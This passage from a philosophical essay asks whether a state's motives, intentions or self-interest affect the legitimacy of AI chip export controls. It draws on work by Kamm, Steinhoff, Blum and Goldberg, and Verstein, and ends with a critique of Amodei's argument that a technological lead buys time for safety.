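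In the political version of the case, a party of religious fanatics wins an election under a liberal constitution. It passes a welfare reform that makes society much more just, after following every legal procedure, giving everyone a fair hearing and trying to offer reasons that all citizens could accept. The party's real purpose is to bring about the Kingdom of God. Brinkmann thinks the fanatics should not have this purpose, but that the reform is fully legitimate. Many readers will suspect that the fanatics would eventually turn on unbelievers, so he changes the case. The fanatics now control only the legislature, while secular liberals run the executive and would resist any drift towards theocracy. Without that threat, it is harder to identify an objection to the reform.

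Brinkmann doesn't put much weight on the example, because he thinks intuitions about legitimacy are less reliable than intuitions about killing. He relies more on what legitimacy is for. If it is a right to rule, it should work like other rights, which protect their holders from some kinds of criticism. You may use your own pen wastefully, and an officer doesn't lose the right to command by having bad motives. Legitimacy also allows people who disagree about policy to settle on a common plan. It can do this only if they can recognise a legitimate decision without first agreeing on its merits or knowing anyone's intentions. An election result is public, whereas the intentions behind a law are often contradictory, hard to discover and easy to lie about.

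The argument applies to good intentions too. Brinkmann's example is a minimum wage that hurts the workers it was supposed to help. Its good purpose does not make it any more legitimate. A court that accepted his view would not reject a competence test for voters merely because legislators hoped to exclude the poor, but it could reject the test for actually excluding them. He allows that some purposes, such as deliberately keeping a minority destitute, may be so plain and so clearly condemnable that they defeat a policy by themselves. American officials have been plain about wanting to stay ahead, but that aim is much less condemnable than wanting people destitute.

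His argument is harder to apply to export controls than to welfare reform. The fanatics won an election in the country they govern and listened to the people who would live under their law, whereas A neither won an election in B nor listened to B's people. Countries also lack a shared procedure for deciding who may restrict whose technology, so they can't set their disagreements aside by appealing to a vote. These differences don't make A's motives relevant again, but they do mean that a ban with an excellent justification could still be illegitimate because of who imposed it and how. B could raise this objection even if A's motives were entirely good.

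### Harm that a state merely foresees

David Enoch makes the narrower claim, in *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State*, that it doesn't matter in itself whether a state intends a harm or merely foresees it. One of his tests is whether a question sounds appropriate from someone who is deciding what to do. If someone already knows how many people will die under each option, it sounds at least somewhat wrong to Enoch for them to ask how many of those people they would personally kill. He thinks such questions sound particularly bad when a state is deciding.

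Enoch also worries that the distinction lets governments evade responsibility, since officials can describe all sorts of harm as an unfortunate side effect. He suspects that people often decide first that a state is responsible and then attribute an intention to it, rather than discovering the intention and reasoning from it. Whether countries literally have mental states depends on what mental states are, and a country such as France has none if they require some kind of inner experience.

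Someone could accept all this and still care about a state's ultimate motive, because Enoch's claim concerns only intended and foreseen harm. But if he is right, the intentionalist argument against the chip ban loses its main premise, that a loss A aims at is harder to justify than an equal loss it foresees. A also couldn't play down the losses of B's harmless companies by saying that it was aiming only at the dangerous laboratories, because losses it foresaw would count as much as losses it intended.

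### Judging the ban without the motive

Suppose another exporter, country D, stops selling chips to B in the same week as A, under an order with the same wording. D has no AI industry and gains nothing. If the two orders have the same effects, it would be odd for B's companies to accept D's and reject A's. They can judge both orders by the danger they address, the burden they impose and whether milder alternatives exist. If a rule restricting dangerous AI passes that test, its author's advantage is irrelevant to whether the rule is justified.

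On this view, a critic should examine what the rule requires. The diffusion rule's requirement that some American companies keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States, for example, would lead an anti-intentionalist to ask how large a share has to stay there to prevent theft and diversion. If a third would be enough, the rest of the requirement burdens other countries without a safety reason, and it would be unjustified even if the officials who wrote it had never considered American industry.

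### Does a government have to believe its own reasons?

Many liberals accept the idea of public reason, which is that a state must justify its laws by reasons that everyone subject to them can reasonably accept. Brinkmann points out that its defenders are often unclear about whether the government must offer such reasons, whether such reasons must exist, or whether the government must act on them. The fanatics offer acceptable reasons, and a good justification for their reform exists, but they act on other reasons. The same ambiguity appears in debates about neutrality, the principle that a state should not favour one controversial idea of the good life over another.

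He thinks the right reading depends on why public reason matters. If the aim is to respect people by not coercing them in ways they could not accept, how they are treated is what counts. Motives matter more if the aim is a political community whose members can rely on each other's regard. It is hard to see A and B as that kind of community.

*Motive Matters* describes a view, common among liberal theorists, that a willingness to meet the standards of public debate is "all the sincerity we need". Hypocrites have to find arguments that others can accept, and this filters out their worst ideas. The filter works better for a welfare reform than for a chip ban, because much of A's evidence about laboratories in B would probably come from spies. Outsiders could not check it and would have to take A's word. A's sincerity then matters indirectly, as part of the evidence that the danger exists.

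John Rawls required sincerity as well as public argument. He held that officials exercise power properly only if they sincerely believe that the reasons they would offer are sufficient, and reasonably think that other citizens might accept them. *Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman, 2008) distinguishes sincerity from candour and connects judges' duties to the value of legal and public justification. Roughly, sincere judges believe the reasons they give, while candid judges also disclose anything else that influenced them. According to the profile *Micah J. Schwartzman*, all this work rests on the idea that a state is legitimate only if citizens and officials publicly justify their decisions.

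Such a requirement threatens self-interested controls less than it seems to, because an official can believe a reason without acting on it. An official in A may be convinced that the risk of a pandemic justifies the ban, yet sign it to help a cousin's company. That official meets Rawls's condition, whereas one who cites the risk while thinking it is nonsense fails it.

*Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* defends a minority position that leaves even more room for mixed motives: a law can be justifiable to everyone even if different people accept it for different reasons. B's doctors might support the ban because they fear an epidemic, and A's manufacturers because they want orders. But the manufacturers' reason isn't one the doctors share, so if the danger turns out to be imaginary, the doctors no longer have a reason to accept the ban.

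In *Public Reason-Honesty, Not Sincerity*, Carey favours a requirement of honesty. An official who is honest in the ordinary sense could admit to wanting the market and then explain why other countries should accept the ban anyway. This seems the most sensible standard for governments, which rarely have pure motives. An official who lies about the reasons for a ban violates this standard and deserves blame. But if the laboratories are as dangerous as the official said, people in B still have the same reason to want them stopped.

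### Who decides the exemptions?

A ban on chip exports does not restrict A's own laboratories. A laboratory in A could also build the kind of model the ban is meant to prevent, such as one that could help a small group make a pandemic virus. The principle behind the ban is therefore something like "nobody may build such a model except in A, or with A's approval". On Scanlon's account, A has to justify the exception as well as the rule, and B will want to know what makes A's laboratories different.

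There may be a good answer, such as that A's laboratories guard their models better or test them more thoroughly. But then the rule should state that difference and exempt anyone who can show it. The diffusion rule partly did this by giving larger allowances to companies that met American security standards. But it also exempted close allies from its caps, and a country outside that group could fairly ask whether an alliance with the United States makes a data centre more secure.

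Suppose that A decides every application for an exemption correctly. B's harmless companies would still depend on A's continued goodwill for something they need, and A competes with them. The companies could reasonably reject a principle that lets an interested party decide such cases alone when a workable alternative exists, such as published criteria with an appeal to a panel from several countries.

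A could reply that no such panel exists and that the laboratories are months from success. A principle that forbade A to act until other governments had agreed on a panel might lead to millions of deaths, so people everywhere could reasonably reject that principle too. This is a good argument for discretion in an emergency, but a much worse one for keeping that discretion for years, or for keeping the criteria secret when publishing them would do little to help anyone evade the ban.

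A state that benefits from an exemption in its own rule will be tempted to see a relevant difference where there is none, so A's self-interest is a reason to read the exemptions closely. But if an exemption is unjustifiable, B can show this from the text and its effects, without knowing anything about who drafted it.

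## The view that safety must at least be a condition of acting

Suppose that the laboratories in B really are dangerous and that A's ban is a fair response with fair exemptions, but that A would have imposed the same ban if the laboratories had been harmless. An anti-intentionalist has no objection to the ban. Others do object, even if they don't require A's officials to be aiming at safety. They think a state may act for its own advantage as long as it would not have acted without the public-spirited justification.

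Frances Kamm gave this position its best-known form in *Ethics for Enemies*, her 2011 book on terror, torture and war.

### Weden's war for oil

In *War for the Wrong Reasons*, Blum and Goldberg (2014) retell Kamm's main example. Germany launches a genocidal war against Norway, and the imaginary nation of Weden attacks Germany and defeats the invasion. Weden's leaders want cheap oil. They know from the start that their attack will stop the genocide, and they would not have attacked otherwise, but only because they need a "fig leaf" against the anger of other countries.

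Kamm thinks that Weden acts permissibly because it meets three conditions:

- Starting the war and fighting it properly will achieve a goal that would be a just cause for war.
- The state knows this.
- The state acts on the condition that the war will achieve that goal.

Weden must also avoid harming civilians in any way that a well-meant intervention would not. Its leaders deserve no gratitude, but Kamm thinks calling them wrongdoers confuses permissibility with virtue. By the same standard, A may ban chip sales even if profit is its only aim, provided that the ban will reduce the risk of a pandemic, A's officials know this, and they would not have imposed the ban without that benefit.

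The position depends on the difference between doing something because it will have an effect and doing it in order to produce that effect. Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, points out that you might decide to go on living because you will not be in pain, even though you do not live in order to be free of pain.

Philosophers often identify what an agent intends by using what Kamm (2004), in *Failures of Just War Theory*, calls the Counterfactual Test. On this test, an agent intends an effect if its absence, with everything else the same, would give the agent a reason not to act. Her 2025 paper describes a case in which the test goes wrong. Bombers destroy a military facility, knowing that the local people will be too busy grieving for dead civilians to rebuild it quickly. If no civilians were going to die, the bombers would call off the raid as pointless. The test therefore implies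 that they intend the deaths, which Kamm denies. She also asks whether the bombers would do anything more to kill the civilians if they unexpectedly survived, however easy and safe it was. If the bombers would not, the deaths were a condition of the raid but not one of its aims.

Her question is useful for export controls too. Suppose A learns that its ban failed to reduce the danger because the laboratories had stockpiled chips, but that a quiet warning to B's health ministry would reduce it. A government aiming at safety would send the warning, while one that only needed a safety justification might not.

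Seumas Miller, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts that Weden lacks the right aim. In the version he discusses, Weden seizes Norwegian oil facilities from the Germans and expects a grateful Norway to favour it in later oil negotiations. Norway can do that only once Germany has given up, so Weden seems to aim at Germany's defeat as a means to the oil. This is a good objection to the example, but it doesn't apply to A. B's customers will switch to A's companies whether or not the risk of a pandemic falls, so A can profit without achieving any safety.

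### Why the state makes safety a condition

Hurka (2014), in *Kamm on Intention and Proportionality in War*, agrees with Kamm that a state need not aim at the just cause, as long as it makes the presence of that cause a necessary condition of going to war. But he thinks she is wrong to set no limits on the state's reasons for doing so.

This might matter in a case where two trade ministers in A both want B's customers, but both wait for a real danger before cutting B off. One waits because she thinks it would be wrong to cut off a trading partner merely for profit. The other waits only because other countries would retaliate against an open trade war. Kamm's conditions seem to treat the two alike.

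Yet the second minister needs only a danger that other countries believe in, whether or not it is real. Kamm could reply that a minister who would settle for a fake danger fails her third condition, since that minister would impose the ban even if it prevented nothing. That seems right, but it means that a fig leaf satisfies her condition only when it is hard to fake. A genocide is very hard to fake, but a secret programme in a foreign laboratory is much easier.

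Steinhoff (2014), in *Just Cause and ‘Right Intention’*, defends a similar but stricter view, on which the agent must both know that the justifying conditions hold and respect them. In one of his cases, Christine knows that Anna is about to attack Bela and that killing Anna is the only way to save Bela's life. Christine doesn't care about Bela and shoots Anna because she has always fantasised about shooting somebody in the head, but she would not have done it without a justification. Steinhoff thinks she acts permissibly, because law and morality should regulate what people do rather than their weird tastes. In another version, Christine is a hired killer who has come to murder Anna anyway and notices only as she draws her gun that the killing is justified. Steinhoff thinks this killing is impermissible.

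He says the same about states. A state may stop a genocide in order to gain power if it conscientiously keeps to the rules of just war. If it would have invaded whether or not those rules allowed it, it has kept to them only by coincidence.

This is probably the best argument for requiring a condition, because a government that would have acted anyway isn't guided by the justification. An anti-intentionalist will answer that Bela is just as safe with the hired killer as with the fantasist, and that contempt for morality is a fault in Christine. Steinhoff himself says that we should not necessarily try to stop an invasion that ends a genocide by accident, although we may condemn it and punish the leaders for attempted aggression. If the same is true of chip bans, B's companies may have a grievance against A's officials but no claim to the chips.

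Kamm's own recent work also puts less weight on the condition. In *Intention and Genocide* she imagines lazy soldiers who set off a bomb that their country needs for its defence, but only to destroy part of an ethnic group. She argues that the act is permissible and not a crime, because the facts that justify it are present, and she leaves open whether the soldiers also wanted the military target as cover. This position is very close to anti-intentionalism, though she adds that a bad intention may still make an act worse if it is already wrong for another reason, such as disproportionate harm to civilians.

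### Roger, Rafa and the criminal law

Gabriella Blum and John Goldberg, law professors at Harvard, test Kamm's view against a smaller case. Roger hates Rafa, who always beats him at tennis. He sees Rafa assaulting a stranger, and nobody else is there to help. Roger doesn't care about the stranger, but he sees a perfect chance to lame his rival, so he slams a plank into Rafa's ankle. He knows this will save the stranger, and he would not have done it without that excuse.

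The law lets people use proportionate force when they reasonably believe it is necessary to protect someone else. Blum and Goldberg know of no statute or decision that settles whether this defence covers Roger. Even if it does, they argue, that gives Kamm little support, because the same defence would also protect a Roger so bitter that he would have attacked Rafa anyway, and Kamm's third condition excludes him.

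Lawmakers can have practical reasons for permitting something immoral. Jurors can often infer whether Roger believed that the stranger was in danger, but they can't reliably infer what he would have done if there had been no stranger. Courts may also want to avoid discouraging rescues. Blum and Goldberg think the United Nations Charter lets a country defend itself against an attack, whatever the country's intentions, mainly because the drafters cared more about peace than about justice. So A's motives may still matter morally even if a treaty or statute lets A restrict exports without anyone examining them.

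In other cases the criminal law is stricter, and a person who provokes an attack as a pretext for violence usually loses the right to claim self-defence, as Texas courts have said explicitly. Kamm can reply that Weden took advantage of a crisis it had not caused. State A could not say the same if it had abandoned a joint inspection scheme so that B's laboratories would become dangerous and give A grounds for a ban.

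Blum and Goldberg see the rule on provocation as part of a wider pattern. The law imposes a duty, such as the duty not to injure people, grants a privilege to breach it in certain circumstances, and withdraws the privilege from those who abuse it. In one of their examples, a professor knows that a former student is unqualified for a job and writes in a reference, falsely and out of spite, that the student has a drinking problem. The professor would not have done this to a qualified student. Courts protect referees who make honest mistakes, but this professor would lose that protection.

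The example is weaker than it looks, because the professor lies. The student's lack of qualifications justifies a bad reference but not a false one, whereas the genocide in Norway does justify a war. The pattern is also hard to apply to exports. Roger needs a privilege because he has a duty not to hit people with planks, but A needs one only if it has promised to keep selling chips, for instance in a trade agreement with an exception for security.

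Blum and Goldberg's other comparison is more persuasive. Sweden, unlike Weden, goes to war to stop the genocide, but it is willing to do so only because cheap oil will help pay for the war. Kamm seems to treat the two countries alike. They think Sweden is sincerely looking for a way to do the right thing, while Weden is looking for an excuse. Most people would surely rather have Sweden as an ally.

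### The same ban from four cabinets

Suppose the chip ban costs state A $10 billion a year in lost sales, and the cabinet will adopt the ban only if it values the benefits at more than that. In every version of this case, the danger is real and the ban is a proportionate response.

- **(a)** The cabinet values the lower risk of a pandemic at $12 billion and the advantage to A's AI companies at $5 billion. Safety alone would have been enough.
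- **(b)** It values safety at $7 billion and the advantage at $6 billion, so it needs both.
- **(c)** It values the advantage at $15 billion and safety at nothing. But other countries can check whether the danger is real, and without one they would retaliate at a cost of $20 billion.
- **(d)** It values the advantage at $15 billion and safety at nothing, and it doesn't expect anyone to retaliate. It would have imposed the ban anyway, and it mentions the pandemic because that sounds better.

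Verstein (2018), in *The Jurisprudence of Mixed Motives*, classifies decision-makers by whether each of their motives would have been enough on its own to make them act. In law, a but-for test checks whether the act would have happened without a particular motive. A main-purpose test, which some courts use and an international commission once proposed for humanitarian interventions, identifies the dominant motive. Kamm's third condition is in effect a but-for test applied to safety.

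| Ban | Intentionalism | Only the justification counts | Safety as a condition (but-for test) | Main-purpose test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Safety was enough | Wrong only if A aimed at a wrongful loss | Permissible | Passes | Passes |
| (b) Both were needed | Wrong only if A aimed at a wrongful loss | Permissible | Passes | Passes narrowly |
| (c) Advantage was the aim, safety a condition | Wrong only if A aimed at a wrongful loss | Permissible | Passes | Fails |
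| (d) Advantage was enough, safety was cover | Wrong only if A aimed at a wrongful loss | Permissible | Fails | Fails |

An intentionalist would judge all four the same way, because the judgment depends on whether A was aiming at a grave harm, such as suffering in B's hospitals, or only at the market.

The but-for test and the main-purpose test give different results for (c), and other figures produce stranger disagreements. Suppose the cabinet values safety at $30 billion and the advantage at $11 billion. Safety is its main purpose, but it would have imposed the ban for the advantage alone, so the ban fails the but-for test. Suppose instead that it values safety at $1 billion and the advantage at $9.5 billion. The ban then passes the but-for test because the advantage alone would not have been enough, although the cabinet's reasons are almost entirely commercial. Verstein argues more generally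 that a primary motive need not be decisive and that even a tiny motive can be.

The first of these results is hard to accept. A cabinet terrified of a pandemic shouldn't fail the test just because it also stands to make a lot of money. A defender of the condition view could avoid this by letting a ban pass if safety was either necessary or sufficient for it, but the cabinet with a token interest in safety would still pass.

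Courts usually apply the but-for test to the bad motive instead of the good one. Verstein (2018) says in *The Failure of Mixed Motives Jurisprudence* that when a boss fires someone for both lawful and prejudiced reasons, courts increasingly find against the boss only if he would not have fired them without the prejudice. Verstein thinks the wide acceptance of this standard is a serious mistake. If commercial advantage counted as the bad motive, the terrified cabinet would pass this test, but (b) and (c) would fail it even though both meet Kamm's condition. Anyone who proposes a but-for test for export controls therefore has to say which motive it applies to.

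### Can anyone know what a government would have done?

Cabinets don't publish figures like these, and ministers may not know what they would have done if the laboratories had been harmless. Verstein also notes that scholars disagree about whether it makes sense to look for the intent of a body like Congress.

The condition view may be easier to apply to a legislature than a main-purpose test. Suppose a legislature of 100 members passes the ban by 55 votes to 45. Forty members vote for it only because of the pandemic, and fifteen only because of the market. No member has mixed motives, but it is unclear what the legislature's own purpose would be. Both reasons were still necessary, because neither group could have passed the ban without the other.

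Blum and Goldberg think a state's intentions are difficult but not impossible to discover, since people can draw inferences from public information. Kamm suggests looking at records of decisions and at choices between alternatives. If generals switch to a plan that is no more effective militarily but destroys more of an ethnic group, they intend the destruction. Similarly, if A's cabinet rejects a narrow ban in favour of a broad one that is no safer but hurts more of B's companies, that is good evidence that it wants to hurt them. This evidence doesn't show whether the cabinet would have imposed any ban if there had been no danger.

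Later events can help tell these cabinets apart. Suppose B closes the laboratories and lets inspectors confirm it. Cabinets (a) and (b) no longer value the benefits at more than $10 billion, and (c) now faces retaliation, so all three lift the ban, while (d) keeps it. If instead the danger remains but a third country's companies win all of B's customers, only (a) keeps the ban. The first change would therefore identify (d) and the second would identify (a), but neither would distinguish (b) from (c).

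A real government may keep a control that has outlived its purpose because officials are used to administering it, or because no politician wants to look soft on B. Dangers also seldom end as clearly as this one, and officials may sincerely fear that the laboratories will reopen. Even if A clearly keeps a ban for profit, an earlier cabinet may have imposed it for safety, so the ban's survival is better evidence of why A keeps it now than of why A first imposed it. This evidence also comes too late for an ally that must decide during the emergency whether to join the ban. The evidence is strongest when a government renews a ban after its own experts have said the danger is over.

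## The view that keeping the lead is itself the safety measure

The arguments so far treat safety and advantage as two separate reasons for A's ban. Some defenders of AI controls say they are the same reason, because a country can take the time to build dangerous technology carefully only if it is well ahead of its rivals. On this view, the ban makes people safer by keeping A ahead, so an official who admits to wanting the lead has nothing to be embarrassed about.

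On this defence, A's plan depends on being ahead and therefore on B falling behind, so A can no longer call B's lost ground an unfortunate side effect. Under the doctrine of double effect, A then needs a stronger justification, which it could probably give if the lead did prevent a catastrophe.

### Amodei's argument

The best-known defender of this view is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he predicted that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, both it and the United States would have such AI, creating a "bipolar world". Amodei doubted that the balance would last, because China could put more talent and money into military uses and already had a huge industrial base. If China couldn't get the chips, only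 the United States and its allies would have such AI for a while. Since AI can help build better AI, they might turn that temporary lead into a lasting one.

The danger this essay describes is Chinese military dominance, and controls make people safer the way a stronger army does. The essay doesn't discuss using the lead to be careful.

Amodei supplied the missing step a year later in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He concedes that taking time to build AI safely is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian countries. He thinks a general halt is impossible because the autocracies would keep going if the democracies stopped. He proposes denying the autocracies chips and chipmaking tools for a few years. This would give democracies a buffer to "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully, while laws at home restrained the race between their own companies. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic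 CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

The argument has since become more ambitious. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes Anthropic and its allies in Washington as now arguing that AI may soon be able to build its own successors, and that this is dangerous enough to justify limiting the pace of the most advanced work. The United States could accept such limits only if China slowed down too, so the same argument supports the tightest possible controls abroad.

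The argument needs five premises:

1. AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe will arrive soon.
2. A country whose rivals are level with it can't afford to be careful.
3. Controls on those rivals give the leading country time.
4. The leading country will use the time to make its systems safe.
5. It can be trusted with the power that the lead brings.

Anthropic has a commercial stake in export controls because it sells access to its Claude models, and a Chinese company with fewer chips is a weaker competitor. Amodei's 2025 essay compares DeepSeek's models unfavourably with Claude. But controls can also hurt Anthropic. *Mythos Danger False Alarm*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, describes how the US government abruptly imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, then abruptly removed them. Amodei also supports rules that would let the government block Anthropic's releases.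 His stake doesn't show that any premise is false, but it is a reason to look for evidence other than his word, especially about how American companies would use extra time.

### How near is the danger?

If dangerous systems are decades away, a lead today helps very little. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) makes this argument about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. A country might sensibly blockade its rivals if it expected to reach superintelligence in a few years using chips that only it had. But the commentary judged that progress from larger models and more computing power "seems to have hit a wall", and concluded that strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market while Chinese chips took their place.

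The reasoning is sound, but the judgment about progress now looks wrong. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from later in 2026, Amodei points to Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability made AI a matter of national security, and to the fact that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. Rhodium Group thinks that AI capable of building its successors without human help is not yet possible but may be close. Even if superintelligence isn't coming, AI can still be dangerous, since a model needs to be good only at virology to help an amateur make a virus.

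The argument for keeping a lead works best if the danger is near, because China might later have its own supply of advanced chips. In January 2026 Amodei put China several years behind the United States in producing such chips in quantity, and he expected the critical period to fall within those years. The events of 2026 have made a near danger more likely. But export controls could also hasten China's development of its own supply. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) argues that controls strengthen the incentives behind China's AI effort by deepening the dependence that drives it.

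### Can level rivals afford to be careful?

The safety case for keeping the lead depends on what the rival states fear. In a race for military dominance, the loser may end up at the winner's mercy, so neither side dares to slow down. If the danger is instead an AI system that nobody can control, a state has much less to gain by going first, because the winner would be harmed too.

Amodei partly accepts this. He is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI, but he thinks biological weapons may be an exception, since "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". The claim that rivals can't cooperate is therefore weakest for catastrophes like bioterrorism, which are also the strongest justification for controls. It is most convincing for military competition, where safety and advantage are hardest to tell apart.

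Some recent evidence suggests that the US and Chinese governments can take precautions together. According to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), they made progress in October on AI safety talks and on a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. But a notification system doesn't require either country to slow down, and the United States is ahead, so these talks are a poor test of how it would behave if the two were level.

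### How much time does a lead buy?

Suppose A's best company will build a dangerous model in month 24 and B's in month 30. Making such a model safe takes ten months of extra work. With a lead of only six months, A has to choose between doing the work and being first. If the chip ban delays B until month 42, A can do the safety work, finish in month 34 and still be eight months ahead.

But if A's companies carry on at full speed, the ban is still worth something, because it delays B's unsafe model by a year, but A's unsafe model arrives in month 24, as it would have without the ban. A's model may also come no later if a second company in A is one month behind the first, because neither company can then spend ten months on safety alone, however far back B is. Amodei's argument therefore needs domestic regulation as well as export controls, because a longer lead over B doesn't by itself give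 A's companies more time for safety.

Controls might also delay B by much less than a year. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double America's computing advantage over Chinese firms in 2027, from 6:1 to 12:1. By 2030 the ratio would be 17:1 if China's chip factories did badly but only 5:1 if they did well. Under a looser policy that let Chinese firms rent American computing power, those 2030 ratios would be 5:1 and 3:1. So if China's factories do well, the strict policy makes only a modest difference by 2030. Better algorithms can also partly replace chips, so the delay in months can't be inferred from the gap in chips alone.

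Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, doubts that any lead in AI can last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. This is good evidence against complacency but weaker evidence against controls, because systems with similar test scores can still differ greatly in what they can do.

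Amodei had already tried to play down DeepSeek, the most famous case of catching up. He estimated that its model performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost was in line with the normal fall in prices. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips, some of which it had probably acquired legally. In his view, controls were meant to stop China from getting millions of chips, and even one million might be hard to smuggle. The smuggling estimate of 1.5 gigawatts in *No Red Flags* makes this less reassuring, because that would power roughly a million chips at one or two kilowatts each, including cooling.

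### What the United States has done with its lead

At first, the Trump administration treated safety rules as a threat to the lead. According to Abiri, the president dismissed AI safeguards in January 2025 as obstacles to "American technological leadership", and Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris the next month that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states. Supporters said the country would otherwise lose the race to China, but the ban never became law.

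Abiri calls this view the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters promise that giving up safety oversight will bring a country a durable lead, faster innovation and greater security. Abiri argues that it will bring none of these. Rivals soon catch up, and clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. Without oversight, the country also becomes more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, biological weapons a little later, and eventually AI that nobody controls. If each country deregulates because it fears the other, both end up less safe, the outcome Abiri calls "mutually assured deregulation" in the paper's title.

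Amodei could agree with much of this, since he wants both a lead and regulation. But Abiri's second point challenges his case for a lead. If good rules barely slow a country down, then countries level with their rivals can adopt them too, and nobody needs a long lead to be careful. The best reply is that some precautions do cause delays. A company can screen its model's answers for dangerous biology without falling behind, but postponing a release for ten months would set it back ten months.

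By late 2026 the record was more mixed. California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring AI companies to disclose their safety practices, and Amodei welcomed an executive order as an incremental step towards a larger role for the federal government. Anthropic had held back a model because of its hacking ability. Amodei now wants compulsory outside tests of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Such a law would give up some of the lead for safety, which disclosure laws hardly do. The federal government has often cited the race as a reason to do less.

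The administration has also given up some of the lead for money by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. According to Brookings, the US government gets 25 percent of the price, and China can buy at most half the volume that American customers buy.

A defender could reply that the lead can still be used later. In his later essay, Amodei lists export controls among the policies that "preserve optionality" until governments are ready to do more. This is a fair point, because a new Congress could pass testing rules in 2027, and they would be easier to pass with China well behind. But the option lasts only until somebody builds the dangerous system. A government that has told everyone "every minute counts" will probably also find it hard to give up ten months.

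### Who holds the keys?

Amodei thinks a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. He means this as a reason for democracies to lead, but it would worry anyone outside the leading country. A longer lead gives the leading country more time for caution, but also makes it easier for that country to dominate everyone else.

Amodei himself writes that neither governments nor companies can safely be given full control of AI. He wants Congress to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and to restrict mass surveillance. These are good proposals, but if the leading country needs them to be trustworthy, it isn't yet trustworthy enough. Amodei's argument may need only the weaker claim that the United States would use the power less badly than China. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* calls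 even that argument strange, because Amodei concedes that the most likely victims of Chinese AI repression are the Chinese people, while his remedy includes helping to arm the American government.

A 2026 exchange about vocabulary raised the same problem. Zilan Qian, a fellow at the Oxford China Policy Lab, published a post called *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*. According to a reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, Qian argued that export controls are not AI safety and that Americans who conflate the two damage the cause of AI safety in China and elsewhere. She described AI researchers who told Chinese acquaintances about their work on export controls, or assumed those acquaintances would support it. She asked why anyone would expect a person from China to help with such research, and quoted the saying "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's views depend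 on where they sit. Her post ended with advice for researchers who want to work with people in China.

The reply accepts the anecdotes and the advice but rejects the conclusion, which it traces to a mistake in the researchers' reasoning. The researchers think that everyone wants to avoid an existential catastrophe and that the spread of powerful AI makes one more likely, so everyone should support export controls, which limit the spread. They forget to ask who would control the AI. Export controls create winners and losers, and people who agree that only a few should have powerful AI can still disagree about who those few should be. On this account, export controls are a safety measure, but nobody should expect the losers to welcome them.

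The reply also answers the objection that controls make China less willing to listen. Some organisations can work on controls while others talk to Chinese laboratories, and it would be condescending to think that Chinese companies will take no precautions without Western help. By analogy with nuclear weapons, it ranks controls with engagement first, controls alone second and engagement alone third. Some evidence suggests that advocates of controls are still listened to in China. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that an influential Chinese account summarised *The Adolescence of Technology* faithfully and called Amodei "gentle and elegant".

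The reply is right that a policy can reduce risk and still have losers. But it treats controls as a safety measure because they mean fewer leaders, whereas Amodei does so because he thinks the leader will use its time well. The reply's reasoning would apply equally if only China had the chips, so a defender of American controls has to argue separately that the United States is the better country to hold them. Qian's Chinese acquaintances could accept everything the reply says about existential risk and still find that separate argument unconvincing.

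The reply also concedes that the safety reason for holding back China's current models is unclear, because today's models are well below the dangerous level. This concession matters more than the dispute over the label, though Mythos Preview has made the claim about today's models hard to believe. The reply also proposes a milder control, under which the United States would sell China no chips but let Chinese companies rent computing power through the cloud, with checks for dangerous work. American policy has since moved the other way. Rhodium Group describes a Commerce Department rule of November 2026 that stops Chinese developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centres.

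### When an advantage counts as a means

The rental proposal suggests a way to test whether A wants its lead only to prevent a pandemic. Suppose A could monitor everything B's laboratories do on rented chips, and this would prevent a pandemic as reliably as the ban. B's harmless companies could then keep working, but A would lose much of its lead. If A wants the lead only to prevent a pandemic, it has no reason to refuse. If it refuses anyway, and not because it doubts the monitoring, then it also wants the lead for some other reason.

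A defender also has to say which advantage improves safety. In Amodei's argument, it is extra time in developing the most advanced systems. If B's customers switch to A's companies, that adds nothing to this time, unless the profits pay for safety research that would not otherwise happen. The White House's wish for the world's AI to run on American technology therefore needs another justification. Amodei is scornful of the idea that selling chips to China helps America "win", and compares it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. Selling chips may well be good for American business, but on his argument it shortens the lead.

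His plan for a coalition of democracies would pass the test in one respect, because he wants it to admit any country that meets its standards, and eventually the whole world. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression as well as manage the risk of catastrophe, so a repressive government would get no chips even if it had the safest laboratories. That may be a good policy, but its purpose is partly to protect human rights, so the need for time isn't enough to justify it.

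Finally, a lead sought only as a means to safety should have a definite size. In the example, A needed ten months for safety work and some margin for error, and an 18-month lead was more than enough. Nobody knows the real figure, which is a reason for a generous margin, but a government that wants time for safety should be able to say roughly what work it plans and how long a lead that work requires. When Sullivan called in 2022 for "as large of a lead as possible", he did not specify the safety work or the length of lead it would require.

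## Mixed motives in humanitarian intervention

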